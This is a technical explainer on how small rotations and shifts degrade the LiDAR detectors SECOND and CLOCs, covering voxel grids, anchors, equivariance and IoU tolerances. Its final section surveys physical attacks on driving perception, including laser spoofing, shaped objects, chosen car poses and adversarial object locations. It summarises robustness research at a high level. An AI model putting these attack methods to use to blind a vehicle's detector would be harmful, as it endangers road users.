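# How small rotations and shifts affect LiDAR object detectors such as SECOND and CLOCs

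## What do SECOND and CLOCs do, and what counts as a small rigid transformation?

LiDAR object detectors find cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the 3D points from a laser scanner and estimate each one's position, size and heading. Self-driving vehicles use these estimates to plan a path around other road users. Most current detectors are neural networks trained on recorded drives in which people have drawn a box around every object.

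*SECOND* (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) describes Sparsely Embedded Convolutional Detection, a detector that uses only LiDAR points. *CLOCs* (Pang, Morris and Radha, 2020) describes a way to combine the candidate boxes of a LiDAR detector with those of a camera detector. CLOCs often uses SECOND as its LiDAR detector, and comparing the two in that case comes close to isolating what the camera adds.

When a car turns by ten degrees or moves a metre further ahead, a detector's box should ideally turn or move with it, keeping the same size and confidence. This property is called equivariance, and real detectors have it only in part.

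### From a laser sweep to a scored box

A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to whatever reflects them. The scanner used for KITTI, a popular driving dataset, has 64 vertically stacked beams and spins ten times a second. Geiger, Lenz and Stiller report that it produces about 1.3 million points a second, with a distance accuracy of 2 cm and a range of 120 m. One turn of the scanner is a sweep, and the roughly 130,000 points of a sweep form a point cloud. Each point has three coordinates and a reflection strength. *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020) reports about 180,000 points per sweep for the Waymo dataset and about 30,000 for nuScenes, whose scanner has 32 beams.

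The LiDAR beams spread out, so the points get sparser with distance. Neighbouring points from the KITTI scanner are 0.09 degrees apart horizontally, or 1.6 cm at 10 m and 8 cm at 50 m. The 64 beams cover 26.8 degrees vertically, with an average gap of about 0.4 degrees. At 50 m that gap is 37 cm, so only about four beams hit a car 1.5 m tall.

For each object, the detector returns a 3D bounding box defined by seven numbers: three for the centre, three for width, height and length, and one for yaw, the rotation about the vertical axis. Pang and colleagues note that KITTI sets the other two rotations to zero for simplicity. The box therefore cannot exactly match the orientation of a car on a ramp, or of a level car seen by a scanner that has tipped forward. Yaw can also be ambiguous, because the front and back of a car can look alike in a sparse cloud. Li, Wang and Wang (2021) observe in *LiDAR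 R-CNN* that predicted headings may flip by 180 degrees for this reason.

Each box comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and downstream software discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. *COMMIT*, a study by Huang, Chu and colleagues of how such detectors withstand rotations and shifts, uses a threshold of 0.8. The score is not necessarily the probability that a box is correct. Pang and colleagues found that the scores of one popular detector, PointRCNN, poorly approximated the actual share of correct boxes.

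Researchers judge the box itself by intersection over union, or IoU: the volume that the predicted box shares with the true one, divided by the volume the two cover together. Take a car 4.5 m long and a predicted box of exactly the right size, displaced lengthwise by d metres. The boxes share a length of 4.5 − d and together span 4.5 + d, while width and height cancel out, so

IoU = (4.5 − d) / (4.5 + d).

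A displacement of 0.79 m gives an IoU of about 0.7, and 1.5 m gives 0.5. Sideways there is far less room, because a car is narrow. The same arithmetic for a car 1.6 m wide, and some trigonometry for a box with the right centre and the wrong yaw, gives these tolerances:

| Only error in the box | IoU falls to 0.7 at | IoU falls to 0.5 at |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced lengthwise | 0.79 m | 1.5 m |
| Displaced sideways | 0.28 m | 0.53 m |
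| Wrong yaw | about 15 degrees | about 30 degrees |

A box with an IoU of 0.5 can thus be half a metre into the next lane or point 30 degrees off, and these are different problems for a driver. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports errors of position, size and orientation separately.

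The standard summary of a detector's results over a whole dataset is average precision (AP). To compute it, one ranks all the boxes by confidence and works down the list, recording precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far) at each step. AP is the average of precision over a set of recall levels. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* computes the precision-recall curve from 3D box overlap on 7,518 test point clouds. It counts a car as found at an IoU of 0.7 and a pedestrian or cyclist at 0.5, and it grades results as easy, moderate or hard according to how large the object appears in the image and how much of it is hidden or cut off. In October 2019 KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* moved from 11 recall levels to 40, so older and newer AP figures are not strictly comparable. The nuScenes dataset matches boxes by the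 distance between their centres instead of IoU.

Scores affect AP only through their order. If every score fell by half, AP would not change, but a vehicle with a score threshold of 0.8 would discard every detection.

### How SECOND works

SECOND improved on VoxelNet, an earlier network whose 3D computations were too slow for driving: 4.4 sweeps a second, against 20 for SECOND.

SECOND first crops the point cloud to a block that extends 70.4 m ahead, 40 m to either side and 4 m in height. It divides this block into voxels, box-shaped cells 0.2 m by 0.2 m on the ground and 0.4 m tall, and assigns each point to its cell. The grid has 352 × 400 × 10 cells, about 1.4 million, of which a typical KITTI sweep occupies only 5,000 to 8,000. The grid is fixed relative to the scanner, which explains much of the detector's reaction to movement.

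Next, a small network turns the points in each occupied voxel, up to 35 per voxel for car detection, into a fixed-length list of numbers called features. SECOND follows VoxelNet's scheme, in which the input for each point is its absolute coordinates, its reflectance and its offset from the average position of the points in the voxel. The network processes each point separately, then keeps the largest value of each feature across the voxel, so the order of the points doesn't affect the result.

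Then come the convolutions that give SECOND its name. A convolution replaces the features at each position p with a weighted sum over p and its neighbours,

y(p) = Σ w(k) · x(p + k),

where k runs over the offsets in a small window and training sets the weights w. Over a grid that is more than 99 per cent empty, nearly all of this work would go to waste. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Focal Sparse Convolutional Networks for 3D Object Detection*, give a clear account of the two usual ways to avoid it. Regular sparse convolution computes an output wherever the window contains at least one occupied voxel. The occupied region swells with each such layer, and the number of features can double or triple. Submanifold sparse convolution computes outputs only at voxels that already hold something, which is cheap but stops information from crossing the gaps between separate clusters of points.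 SECOND uses several submanifold layers, then one regular layer that merges neighbouring levels of height, and then repeats the pattern. Yan and colleagues measured a fourfold gain in training speed and a threefold gain at run time over ordinary dense convolution.

This stage reduces the ten height levels to two. SECOND stacks the features from both levels into a bird's-eye-view map, a flat map of the ground seen from above, with 128 numbers in each cell. The remaining problem resembles detection in a photograph, and SECOND handles it with a familiar type of 2D network. For cars, this network outputs a map of 200 × 176 cells, each 0.4 m across.

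SECOND places two anchors at every cell, one at a yaw of 0 degrees and one at 90, for a total of 70,400. Each anchor is a template box with the average dimensions of a car (1.6 m wide, 3.9 m long, 1.56 m tall). For each anchor, the network outputs a confidence score, a direction label and seven corrections that turn the template into a final box. Position corrections are fractions of the template's diagonal (or its height, for the vertical correction), size corrections are logarithms of a ratio, and the yaw correction is a difference of angles. During training, an anchor counts as a car if its IoU with a real car's box exceeds 0.6 and as background if it stays below 0.45; training ignores anchors in between. Only four to six anchors match a typical car, while about 70,000 match nothing, so Yan and colleagues used a "focal" loss, −α(1 − p)^γ log p with γ = 2, where p is the probability the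 network gives to the right answer. The factor (1 − p)^γ shrinks the penalty on easy background cases, which would otherwise dominate the loss.

A box turned by 180 degrees in yaw occupies the same space, but VoxelNet's training penalised the difference as a huge error. SECOND instead penalises the sine of the angular error, which is zero at both 0 and 180 degrees. Because this penalty does not distinguish front from back, a separate classifier predicts the direction. The classifier has a low weight in training (0.2, against 2.0 for the box corrections) so that objects whose direction cannot be determined do not dominate. SECOND reached 76.48 per cent AP on moderate cars in KITTI's validation data with this method, against 74.79 with an earlier encoding that represents the angle as a vector.

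The output still contains many overlapping boxes for the same car. A last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily.

Yan and colleagues reported that SECOND reached 73.66 per cent AP on KITTI's test set for cars at moderate difficulty. It failed mainly on objects with few points. It missed many distant cars with fewer than ten points and often got the rotation and size of sparse objects wrong, even though the data had not been deliberately disturbed.

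### How CLOCs adds a camera

CLOCs is a late fusion method that combines the candidate boxes from a LiDAR detector and an image detector before non-maximum suppression discards any. Pang and colleagues based it on the observation that a real car should appear in the same place in both sensors, while false alarms seldom coincide. The method works with any pair of detectors and leaves both unchanged. Pang and colleagues obtained their main SECOND result with Cascade R-CNN, an image detector that outputs 2D boxes with scores, while Huang and colleagues used the older Faster R-CNN.

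For each 3D candidate, CLOCs projects the eight corners of the box into the camera image, using the calibration that records how the two sensors sit relative to each other. It draws the rectangle that encloses the projected corners and computes the IoU of that rectangle with each 2D candidate. A pair with any overlap becomes a set of four numbers:

- the IoU of the two rectangles in the image
- the confidence of the 2D detector
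- the confidence of the 3D detector
- the distance from the LiDAR to the 3D box, scaled to a standard range

CLOCs drops pairs of 2D and 3D candidates that don't overlap in the image. If a 3D candidate overlaps no 2D candidate, CLOCs still keeps it and sets the missing IoU and 2D score to −1, because the LiDAR sometimes detects objects that the camera misses.

A very small network then turns each set of four numbers into one, processing each pair separately. It has four layers, with 18, 36, 36 and 1 outputs, and roughly 2,100 adjustable weights. If a 3D candidate is paired with several 2D candidates, CLOCs uses the highest result as the 3D candidate's new confidence score. The whole step adds less than 3 milliseconds per frame.

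CLOCs does not change the seven numbers of each box. It can rank a well-placed candidate above a badly placed one, but it cannot move a box or detect a car for which SECOND has proposed no box.

On KITTI's test set, CLOCs raised AP for moderate cars from 72.55 per cent (SECOND alone, at 40 recall levels) to 78.45, and the gain was larger for hard cases than for easy ones. By distance, it was largest between 40 and 50 m, where LiDAR points are scarce. Pang and colleagues also removed the inputs one at a time, on validation data where SECOND alone scored 79.94 and the full CLOCs 82.73. Without the 3D confidence, AP fell to 38.64, so a drop in SECOND's own scores is serious for CLOCs too. Without the IoU, AP was 78.95, slightly below SECOND alone. The camera's benefit therefore depends on the geometric match between the two views, which can be no more accurate than the calibration. The ablation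 suggests that late fusion's tolerance of misalignment is a matter of degree, although it is often presented as the most tolerant kind of fusion and Pang and colleagues contrast it with methods that need pixel-level correspondence.

The design remains in use. *CLOCs-R* (2026) extends it with radar for long-range detection.

### Other detectors that serve as comparisons

Chandorkar and colleagues divide LiDAR detectors into those that work on a grid, those that work on raw points, and hybrids of the two. They split the grid detectors further into voxel and pillar detectors. SECOND is a voxel detector. PointPillars (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) replaces the voxels with vertical columns, so it needs only fast 2D convolutions and runs at 62 sweeps a second. CenterPoint (Yin and colleagues) predicts a map with a peak at the centre of each object, then reads off size and yaw at the peak, without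 using anchors. PointRCNN (Shi, Wang and Li, 2018) works on the raw points. It picks out the points that belong to objects, proposes a box from each, and refines the boxes in a second stage.

Two other fusion detectors combine camera and LiDAR data earlier than CLOCs does. MVX-Net, by Sindagi, Zhou and Tuzel (2019), projects each LiDAR point or voxel into the image and attaches the image features at that location to it. FocalsConv, by Chen and colleagues, learns which voxels should spread their features to their neighbours, and its fusion version mixes camera features into those voxels. *Learning Auxiliary Monocular Contexts Helps Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Liu, Xue and Wu, 2021) introduced MonoCon, which uses a single camera and no LiDAR, so it must infer distance from appearance.

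### Four kinds of rigid movement

A rigid transformation sends every point p to

p ↦ Rp + t,

where R is a rotation matrix and t a fixed shift. It changes no distance within the thing it moves, since the shift cancels when one subtracts two points and a rotation preserves length. For a yaw rotation by an angle θ, the new coordinates are x cos θ − y sin θ and x sin θ + y cos θ, and height stays the same.

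A rotation by θ moves a point at distance r from the axis by 2r sin(θ/2). If a 4.5 m car turns by 10 degrees about its own centre, its corners move about 0.4 m and its centre stays in place. If the whole scene turns by 10 degrees about the scanner, a car 20 m away moves 3.5 m. "Small" is therefore a loose term, and the experiments cover rotations of up to about 30 degrees and shifts from centimetres to a few metres. Huang and colleagues chose 30 degrees because a car changing lanes usually turns by less.

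It also matters a great deal what moves relative to what.

**The whole cloud moves.** If someone knocks the scanner on its mount, every point undergoes the same rotation R and translation t in the scanner's coordinates. The detector should then move all its boxes by the same R and t, leaving their sizes and scores unchanged. Even if it does, the boxes will be in the wrong place if the vehicle's software still assumes the old mounting. An unnoticed turn of one degree puts a car at 50 m almost 0.9 m to the side of its true position, more than enough to bring the IoU below 0.5.

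**One object moves.** The car ahead turns or brakes while the road, the buildings and the ego vehicle (the one that carries the sensors) stay still. Only that car's box should change. The car's body moves rigidly, but the recorded points don't, because a turned car exposes a different side to the scanner and the beams hit it in new places. The car also blocks the beams from a different area behind it. Rotating the recorded points in a file is therefore a slightly different test from turning the car and scanning again, which a driving simulator can do.

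**One sensor moves relative to another.** The LiDAR cloud may be normal while the camera's recorded position, its extrinsic calibration, is wrong. This doesn't affect SECOND, which uses no camera, but in CLOCs the projected rectangles land in the wrong part of the image. Seen from behind, a car 1.6 m wide spans about 9 degrees at 10 m but less than 2 degrees at 50 m, so a sideways error of one degree leaves an image IoU of about 0.8 for the near car and 0.3 for the far one. The error therefore does the most harm at long range, where the camera helps CLOCs most. Designers of fusion detectors create the same misalignment in training when they rotate the point cloud but not the image. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues undo the recorded rotation before they project each voxel into the image. If the detector also uses a camera, a knocked LiDAR scanner both moves the whole cloud and causes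 this misalignment.

**Parts of one sweep move relative to each other.** At ten turns a second, a sweep takes 0.1 seconds. In that time a vehicle at 72 km/h travels 2 m, and one cornering at 30 degrees a second turns by 3 degrees. Points from the start and end of the sweep therefore come from different viewpoints, each with its own R and t, so the sweep as a whole is not a rigid copy of the scene. Motion compensation corrects for this if the vehicle's own movement is known accurately. The beams cross a single car at 50 m in about half a millisecond, so each distant object keeps its shape almost perfectly, and the distortion mostly affects the positions of objects relative to one another.

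### Random and worst-case transformations

Training for detectors like SECOND includes rotations and shifts. To train SECOND, Yan and colleagues rotated each labelled object by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction, shifted it at random, and then rotated the whole scene by up to 45 degrees. Both angle ranges are wider than most rotations that count as small, so the network might be expected to handle a 10-degree rotation well.

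The conclusion does not follow, because random sampling estimates average robustness, not worst-case robustness. Let m(z) be the detector's performance under a transformation z from an allowed range Z. Average robustness is the mean of m(z) over random draws from Z, and worst-case robustness is the minimum over all of Z. Suppose a detector finds the car at every yaw between −30 and 30 degrees except within one interval 0.6 degrees wide. Its average detection rate is 99 per cent and its worst-case rate is zero. A hundred random tests would all miss that interval more than a third of the time.

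Huang and colleagues use a strict, worst-case standard, assuming an adversary who can pick any angle or distance in the range. For a vehicle in ordinary traffic, the average may be a better guide to how often something goes wrong. But the worst case can also occur without an adversary, because a car changing lanes turns through a continuous range of angles. If the detector fails in a narrow band of that range, the car will pass through the band, though perhaps for only a frame or two.

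## Why can a small rotation or shift change what the detector sees?

For a detector f, a point cloud x and a transformation T, equivariance means

f(Tx) = T f(x).

On the left, the points move before the detector runs, while on the right, the detector runs first and then its boxes move. If T is a yaw rotation by θ, it rotates the centre of each box, adds θ to the box's yaw, and leaves its size and score unchanged. *Transformation-Equivariant 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition for movements in the road plane, where most movement in traffic happens.

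SECOND satisfies the equation approximately, and almost exactly for certain shifts. When it violates the equation, the predicted box may be off by only a millimetre, or it may be missing altogether. We can use the network's structure to identify where errors can enter, but we can only measure their size by experiment.

### Shifts that fit the grid

SECOND owes what equivariance it has to convolution. Suppose the features x move by a whole number of cells s, so that the new features are x′(p) = x(p − s). The convolution then gives

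y′(p) = Σ w(k) · x(p + k − s) = y(p − s),

which is the old output moved by s. This works because the weights w(k) depend on the offset k and not on the position p.

With striding, a small shift of the input can change a convolution's output values instead of just moving them. A convolution with a stride of 2 computes an output only at every second cell, which halves the resolution. Shifting the input by two cells moves the output by one, but shifting it by one cell makes the layer read the positions it skipped before. For example, a stride-2 layer that simply copies the values it reads turns the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 0. After a shift of one cell, it returns 1, 1, 1.

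The network is therefore exactly equivariant only to shifts by a multiple of its coarsest cell size. In SECOND as Yan and colleagues published it, the 3D layers reduce resolution only along the height axis. The 2D network then has three stages, with cells of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 m, and converts all three outputs to 0.4 m cells. A 0.4 m shift is one whole cell in the output map but only a quarter of a cell in the coarsest stage.

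Many later studies run SECOND in OpenPCDet, an open-source toolbox that uses much finer voxels on KITTI than the original. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this version's 3D layers reduce the resolution eightfold. The output cells are therefore the same size in both versions.

| | SECOND as published | SECOND in OpenPCDet |
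|---|---|---|
| Voxel width | 0.2 m | 0.05 m |
| Voxel height | 0.4 m | 0.1 m |
| Coarsest cell in the network | 1.6 m | 0.8 m |
| Output cell | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |

Even a shift of exactly 1.6 m leaves some differences. The features of each voxel include the absolute coordinates of its points, which change with any shift. The anchors may also be slightly misaligned with the cells. The *API Documentation* of MMDetection3D, another open-source toolbox, describes an anchor generator that spaces anchors evenly between the limits of the range, so their centres do not match the feature grid. On a map of 176 cells, the mismatch grows by about 2 mm per cell, which is negligible for a small shift.

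The limits of the input range matter more. SECOND discards every point more than 1 m above the scanner. If the scanner tips forward by 2 degrees, a car 50 m ahead appears 1.75 m higher in the scanner's coordinates, and the top third of a typical car falls outside the range. Even when no points are discarded, convolution does not protect against vertical shifts, because SECOND turns the remaining height levels into separate features with separate weights.

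### Rotations

Rotating the features x by R gives x′(p) = x(R⁻¹p). The convolution returns a rotated copy of its old output only if w(Rk) = w(k) for every offset k, meaning the weights must be the same in all directions. Nothing in SECOND's training enforces this, so its filters can respond differently to an edge along the road and the same edge across it. This can happen even though a 90-degree rotation moves the voxels of a square grid exactly onto other voxels. Wu and colleagues describe sparse convolution as equivariant to shifts but not to rotations or reflections.

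Designers can build some rotation equivariance into a detector, as Yu, Wu and Yi did in *Rotationally Equivariant 3D Object Detection* (2022). But Wu and colleagues concede that their own detector is only approximately equivariant, because it handles only a few angles and still sorts points into voxels.

At small angles the grid doesn't map onto itself, so the points also regroup. Take a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. Each corner lies √(2.25² + 0.9²) = 2.42 m from the centre, and a turn of 10 degrees about the centre moves it by

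2 × 2.42 × sin 5° ≈ 0.42 m.

That distance is about one output cell, or about two voxels in the published SECOND and eight in OpenPCDet. A point half a metre from the centre moves only 9 cm and may stay in its voxel. The network therefore receives a new arrangement of occupied voxels, each holding a somewhat different set of points.

Much smaller movements also change which voxels some points fall in. If points lie at random in voxels of width v and move a distance d along one axis, with d smaller than v, a fraction d/v of them will cross into another voxel. A 1 cm shift therefore moves 5 per cent of the points to a different voxel when voxels are 0.2 m wide, and 20 per cent when they are 0.05 m wide.

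The change is more abrupt for flat surfaces. The back of a car straight ahead is nearly perpendicular to the road, so its points have almost the same forward coordinate and can all cross a voxel border together. A 10-degree rotation spreads this 1.8 m wide surface over 1.8 × sin 10° = 0.31 m of depth. One row of occupied voxels then becomes a staircase two or three rows deep with 0.2 m voxels, or about seven rows deep with 0.05 m voxels.

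Li and colleagues argue that the loss of exact position inside a voxel, known as quantization error, limits the accuracy of all voxel-based detectors. But a trained network can make up for much of the regrouping of points, because voxel features keep some information about where the points lie and the position corrections in the output are continuous.

### Anchors and the shortage of turned cars

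SECOND's anchors have yaw angles of 0 and 90 degrees, so any car is within 45 degrees of one of them, and the network has to predict the remaining angle. If an anchor and a car have the same size and centre, their IoU is 0.80 when the car is turned 10 degrees from the anchor, 0.66 at 20 degrees and 0.56 at 30 degrees. An anchor needs an IoU of at least 0.6 to count as a car in training, so 30 degrees is already too far. At 45 degrees the IoU with either anchor is 0.41, and both would count as background. OpenPCDet avoids this by rounding the car's yaw to the nearest grid axis before it measures the overlap.

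Most cars in the training data need only a small correction, because roads are straight and the recording vehicle was driving along one. Yin and colleagues sorted the vehicles in Waymo's validation data by the angle between their heading and the nearest axis, then tested one detector with anchors and one without. The scores in the table are a version of AP in which a correct box counts for less when its heading is wrong.

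| Angle to the nearest axis | Share of vehicles | With anchors | Without anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 degrees | 81.4% | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| 15 to 30 degrees | 10.5% | 47.7 | 46.4 |
| 30 to 45 degrees | 8.1% | 45.4 | 51.6 |

If vehicles pointed in all directions equally, each band would hold a third of them. Yin and colleagues take the results as evidence that anchors handle rotated boxes badly. For vehicles, the last row supports this, but the middle row does not. Without anchors, accuracy still fell by 21 points between the first band and the second, slightly more than with anchors, so something else must account for most of that drop. An obvious possible cause is that vehicles at those angles are scarce in the training data. The bands also contain different vehicles, not the same ones rotated. Vehicles at odd angles are probably more common at junctions and in car parks, where other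 objects often hide part of them.

The random rotations in SECOND's training supply the missing yaw angles without adding new views of the cars. Rotating the whole scene about the scanner moves each car around with it, so a car recorded from behind still has points only on its back.

### Where small changes become large ones

A small rotation or shift can remove a detection by lowering its confidence below the score threshold. For example, if a rotation lowers the confidence of a well-placed box from 0.81 to 0.79, a vehicle with a threshold of 0.8 discards the box.

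Non-maximum suppression can also turn a small change in score into a jump in the position of the output box. Suppose two overlapping candidates for one car score 0.84 and 0.83. A rotation or shift that changes either score by 0.02 can reverse their order, so the detector outputs the other box. This is harmless if the boxes nearly coincide, but serious if the box now kept has the wrong length or yaw, because suppression has deleted the better one.

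A small rotation can also reverse the predicted heading. In the published SECOND, the direction classifier learns one label for cars with a yaw above zero and another for the rest. This boundary matches the yaw of one of the anchors, so a one-degree turn can change the correct label for a car aligned with that anchor. If the classifier's output is then inconsistent with the yaw correction, the final heading is wrong by 180 degrees. The box still occupies the right space, but a planner would treat the car as facing the other way. OpenPCDet moves the boundary by 45 degrees, to headings that few cars have.

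### Turning the points and turning the car

Let s be the scene, T a small rotation or shift, and L the scanner, which converts the scene into points. A researcher who edits a recorded cloud moves the points after the scan, so the detector receives T L(s). On the road, or in a simulator that scans the scene again, the car moves before the scan, so the detector receives L(Ts).

The two inputs are nearly the same if the whole scene turns about the scanner's vertical axis, because the beams then hit the same surfaces in the same pattern. They differ considerably if only one car turns.

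When KITTI's scanner is 20 m directly behind a car 1.8 m wide, neighbouring points on the car are 3.1 cm apart, so each beam that hits it records about 57 points on its back and none on its side. If the car turns 10 degrees, the back spans 1.77 m across the line of sight and the side another 0.78 m, which adds about 25 points per beam. Roughly 30 per cent of the points in the new scan are on a surface that was missing from the old one. Rotating the recorded points instead still leaves 57 points per beam on the back and none on the side, which no scanner in that position could have recorded.

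When a car is turned by editing the LiDAR file, the empty region behind it also keeps its old shape. Points that the turned car should hide remain, and the newly exposed road has no points.

Distance also matters because the number of points on a car falls with the square of its distance. A car that moves from 20 to 22 m should therefore lose about 17 per cent of its points, but an edited copy keeps them all. Wu and colleagues partly correct for this during training. They move a nearby car further away, divide its points into cells that match the scanner's angular resolution, keep one point per cell, and delete random parts to imitate occlusion. This thins out the car's surfaces but cannot add any that the scanner never recorded.

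SECOND performs worse on sparser point clouds. Eskandar and colleagues trained it on KITTI's 64-beam data and tested it on copies with fewer beams. Its AP for cars was 73.5 per cent with 32 beams and 50.7 per cent with 16. They attribute such losses to the empty voxels that appear between beams. Increasing the voxel height from 0.0625 m to 0.125 m generally improved results on the sparser clouds by 2 to 7 points for SECOND and two other detectors.

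A partial view also makes the centre of the box harder to find. Yin and colleagues point out that the sensor often sees only the side of an object, not its centre. For a car seen from behind, the centre lies 2.25 m beyond the rear bumper, in a direction that the detector must infer. An error of 10 degrees in that direction shifts the predicted centre 0.39 m to the side, which alone brings the IoU below 0.7.

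An edited cloud contains the same information about the car as the original, so any change in the detector's output other than the movement itself is the detector's error. A new scan changes that information and sometimes improves it, as in the example, where the car gains about 40 per cent more points when it turns. An edited cloud is physically impossible, so it can cause failures that would never happen on the road. SECOND may tolerate such clouds fairly well, because Yan and colleagues trained it on cars whose recorded points they had rotated in the same way.

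### A precedent from photographs

Research on image detectors had already shown that tiny shifts can matter. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) placed each photograph from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, on a slightly larger black background in four positions that differed by at most one pixel horizontally and vertically. They ran three detectors on all four versions, then searched for the selections of one version per photograph that gave the highest and lowest AP over the dataset. The 5,000 photographs allow 2^10,000 combinations, so they optimised one photograph at a time.

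At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the best and worst choices differed by 5.1 AP points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN (55.7 to 62.1) and 8.1 for CenterNet. Each detector's ordinary AP fell near the middle of its range, so a standard benchmark score is roughly an average case.

A shift of one pixel moves an image by exactly one input cell. Nothing crosses a cell border, so the whole gap must arise later in the network. Manfredi and Wang looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

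- Blurring the features before each reduction in resolution, which softens the effect of striding, cut the gap by about 30 per cent. For Faster R-CNN it fell from 6.4 to 4.6 points.
- Raising CenterNet's output to the full resolution of the image barely helped, with a fall from 8.1 to 7.6.
- Aerial photographs, in which objects have no usual place in the frame, gave gaps of 4.8 to 5.8 points. The test addressed the possibility that networks learn where objects tend to appear, since convolutional networks can infer absolute position from the zeros that pad the edges of an image.

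Striding therefore explains some of the gap, but a good part of it remained unexplained. SECOND's 2D network also uses striding, so it likely has the same weakness. The size of the effect may differ, because a car seen from above stays the same size at every distance, and because a rotation or shift also regroups the LiDAR points.

### A precedent from single 3D shapes

In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked networks that classify a single object, such as a chair or a traffic cone, from 2,048 points. Their attack needs only the network's output. It divides the possible rotations about three axes into 64 blocks, tries random rotations from them, and chooses more often from blocks that have produced errors. Within ten attempts per shape, it made four networks misclassify 95.7 to 98.3 per cent of the shapes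 in ModelNet40, a standard collection. A single attempt succeeded 80 to 93 per cent of the time.

These rotations could reach 180 degrees about every axis, so many shapes were on their side or upside down. Zhao and colleagues also tested narrower ranges on one of the four networks, PointNet, with up to 100 attempts per shape. A stronger attack, which used the network's internal gradients, added a slight distortion to the rotation.

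| Largest angle about each axis | Success with rotation alone | Success with rotation and distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 degrees | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11.25 degrees | 69.5% | 99.8% |
| 5.6 degrees | 18.0% | 98.2% |
| 2.8 degrees | 5.5% | 95.5% |

Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract a success rate above 95 per cent within an "imperceptible rotation range" of 2.81 degrees. They achieved that rate with their stronger attack, which was not rigid because it changed some lengths by around 15 per cent on average. Rotation alone almost always failed at 2.81 degrees. It usually succeeded at 11.25 degrees, but rotations of that size about three axes can combine to a total of about 20 degrees.

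These results do not apply directly to SECOND. The four networks, like SECOND, were trained only with rotations about the vertical axis, and the attack added rotations about the other two axes. A car changing lanes turns about the vertical axis, so its rotation is the kind they were trained on. A classifier also has to choose among 40 categories for a complete shape that is already centred and scaled, while a detector has to find a partly visible car in a street and estimate its box. PointNet works on raw points, so the attack did not involve voxels or anchors.

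The closest parallel in driving is a scanner tilted forward or sideways. SECOND's training rotates scenes only in yaw, so it does not include such tilts.

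## Are rotations and shifts a realistic threat?

Rotations and shifts happen in traffic without any attacker, as cars change lanes, turn at junctions and stop suddenly. Huang and colleagues model such movements by rotating the car ahead to represent turning and changing its distance to represent sudden braking. Their adversary picks a single number, an angle or a distance, and applies that change to both the camera image and the point cloud, as would happen if a real car moved. Comparing the two sensors would therefore not reveal the attack.

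### What an attacker has to control

Brute-force search can find the worst case when there is only one parameter. Testing every yaw from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 0.1 degrees takes 601 trials, or half a minute at SECOND's speed of 20 sweeps a second, plus the time to simulate the scans. Each extra parameter multiplies the number of trials. With 100 forward and 100 sideways positions for every angle, the search grows to 6 million trials and about three and a half days of detector time. An attacker who could edit every point in a KITTI sweep would have about 390,000 coordinates to choose, far too many for brute-force search.

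An attacker can turn a car without access to the other vehicle's software, but to find the angle that most disrupts detection, they need scans of a similar scene and a copy of the detector, or at least a way to query it. A driver could also reach that angle by chance, without the detector or the scans.

Other attacks on LiDAR detectors demand more control:

| Method | What the attacker controls | What it takes |
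|---|---|---|
| Edit the recorded points | Coordinates of thousands of points | Access to the vehicle's software |
| Fire lasers at the scanner | False or missing points in one sector | Special equipment, precise timing |
| Place a specially shaped object | The object's surface and position | Optimisation against a detector, accurate manufacture |
| Place ordinary objects | The positions of a few objects | Scans of the site, queries to a detector |
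| Choose a car's pose | One angle or distance | A car, and knowledge of which pose is bad |
| Disturb the vehicle's position estimate | Small errors that vary during a sweep | False satellite signals that get past the other sensors |

Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, call laser attacks costly and conspicuous because they need precise timing and specialised equipment. Where they work, the best of these attacks can replace or remove nearly all the points in a sector about 80 degrees wide.

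Attacks that use shaped objects don't need lasers. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used a simulated LiDAR to optimise an object's shape, then 3D-printed the object and misled a LiDAR system on a moving car. But these attacks can be sensitive to small errors in placement. In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) tested an earlier attack that hides a car by putting a shaped object on its roof. Moving the object by 15 cm reduced the attack's success rate from 77 to 43 per cent.

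### Another driver chooses the pose

The most direct way to exploit a bad angle is to put a car at that angle, which is easy with a parked car and much harder with a moving one. Unless it skids, a car travels roughly in the direction it points, so at 50 km/h a yaw of 10 degrees to the lane carries it sideways at 2.4 m/s. It crosses a 3.5 m lane in about 1.5 seconds, or 15 sweeps, and at 30 degrees it does so in about half a second.

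An ordinary three-second lane change at that speed needs an average yaw of only about 5 degrees, so larger angles come mostly from junctions, car parks and vehicles stopped at an angle. Still, nearly a fifth of the vehicles in the Waymo data that Yin and colleagues sorted pointed more than 15 degrees away from the nearest axis.

Lou and colleagues criticise attacks that require driving a car along a precomputed path, because this is hard to do precisely. An attacker using a bad pose needs to reach it only for a moment, but would still have to be at the right angle and distance from a moving victim. If the detector misses the car for only one or two sweeps, the miss may do little harm, because driving software tracks objects over time. If the bad angles form a narrow band, a moving attacker would struggle to stay within it. A stationary car can stay at a bad angle indefinitely, although the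 victim's view of it changes as the victim approaches.

### Ordinary objects in chosen places

Zhu and colleagues asked whether an attacker could hide a car without turning it or building anything special. They looked for "adversarial locations", places near a car where a few extra LiDAR points lower the detector's confidence, whatever object reflects them. Using only the detector's output, they tried many random sets of locations, kept the sets that lowered the confidence most, and removed the locations that contributed least.

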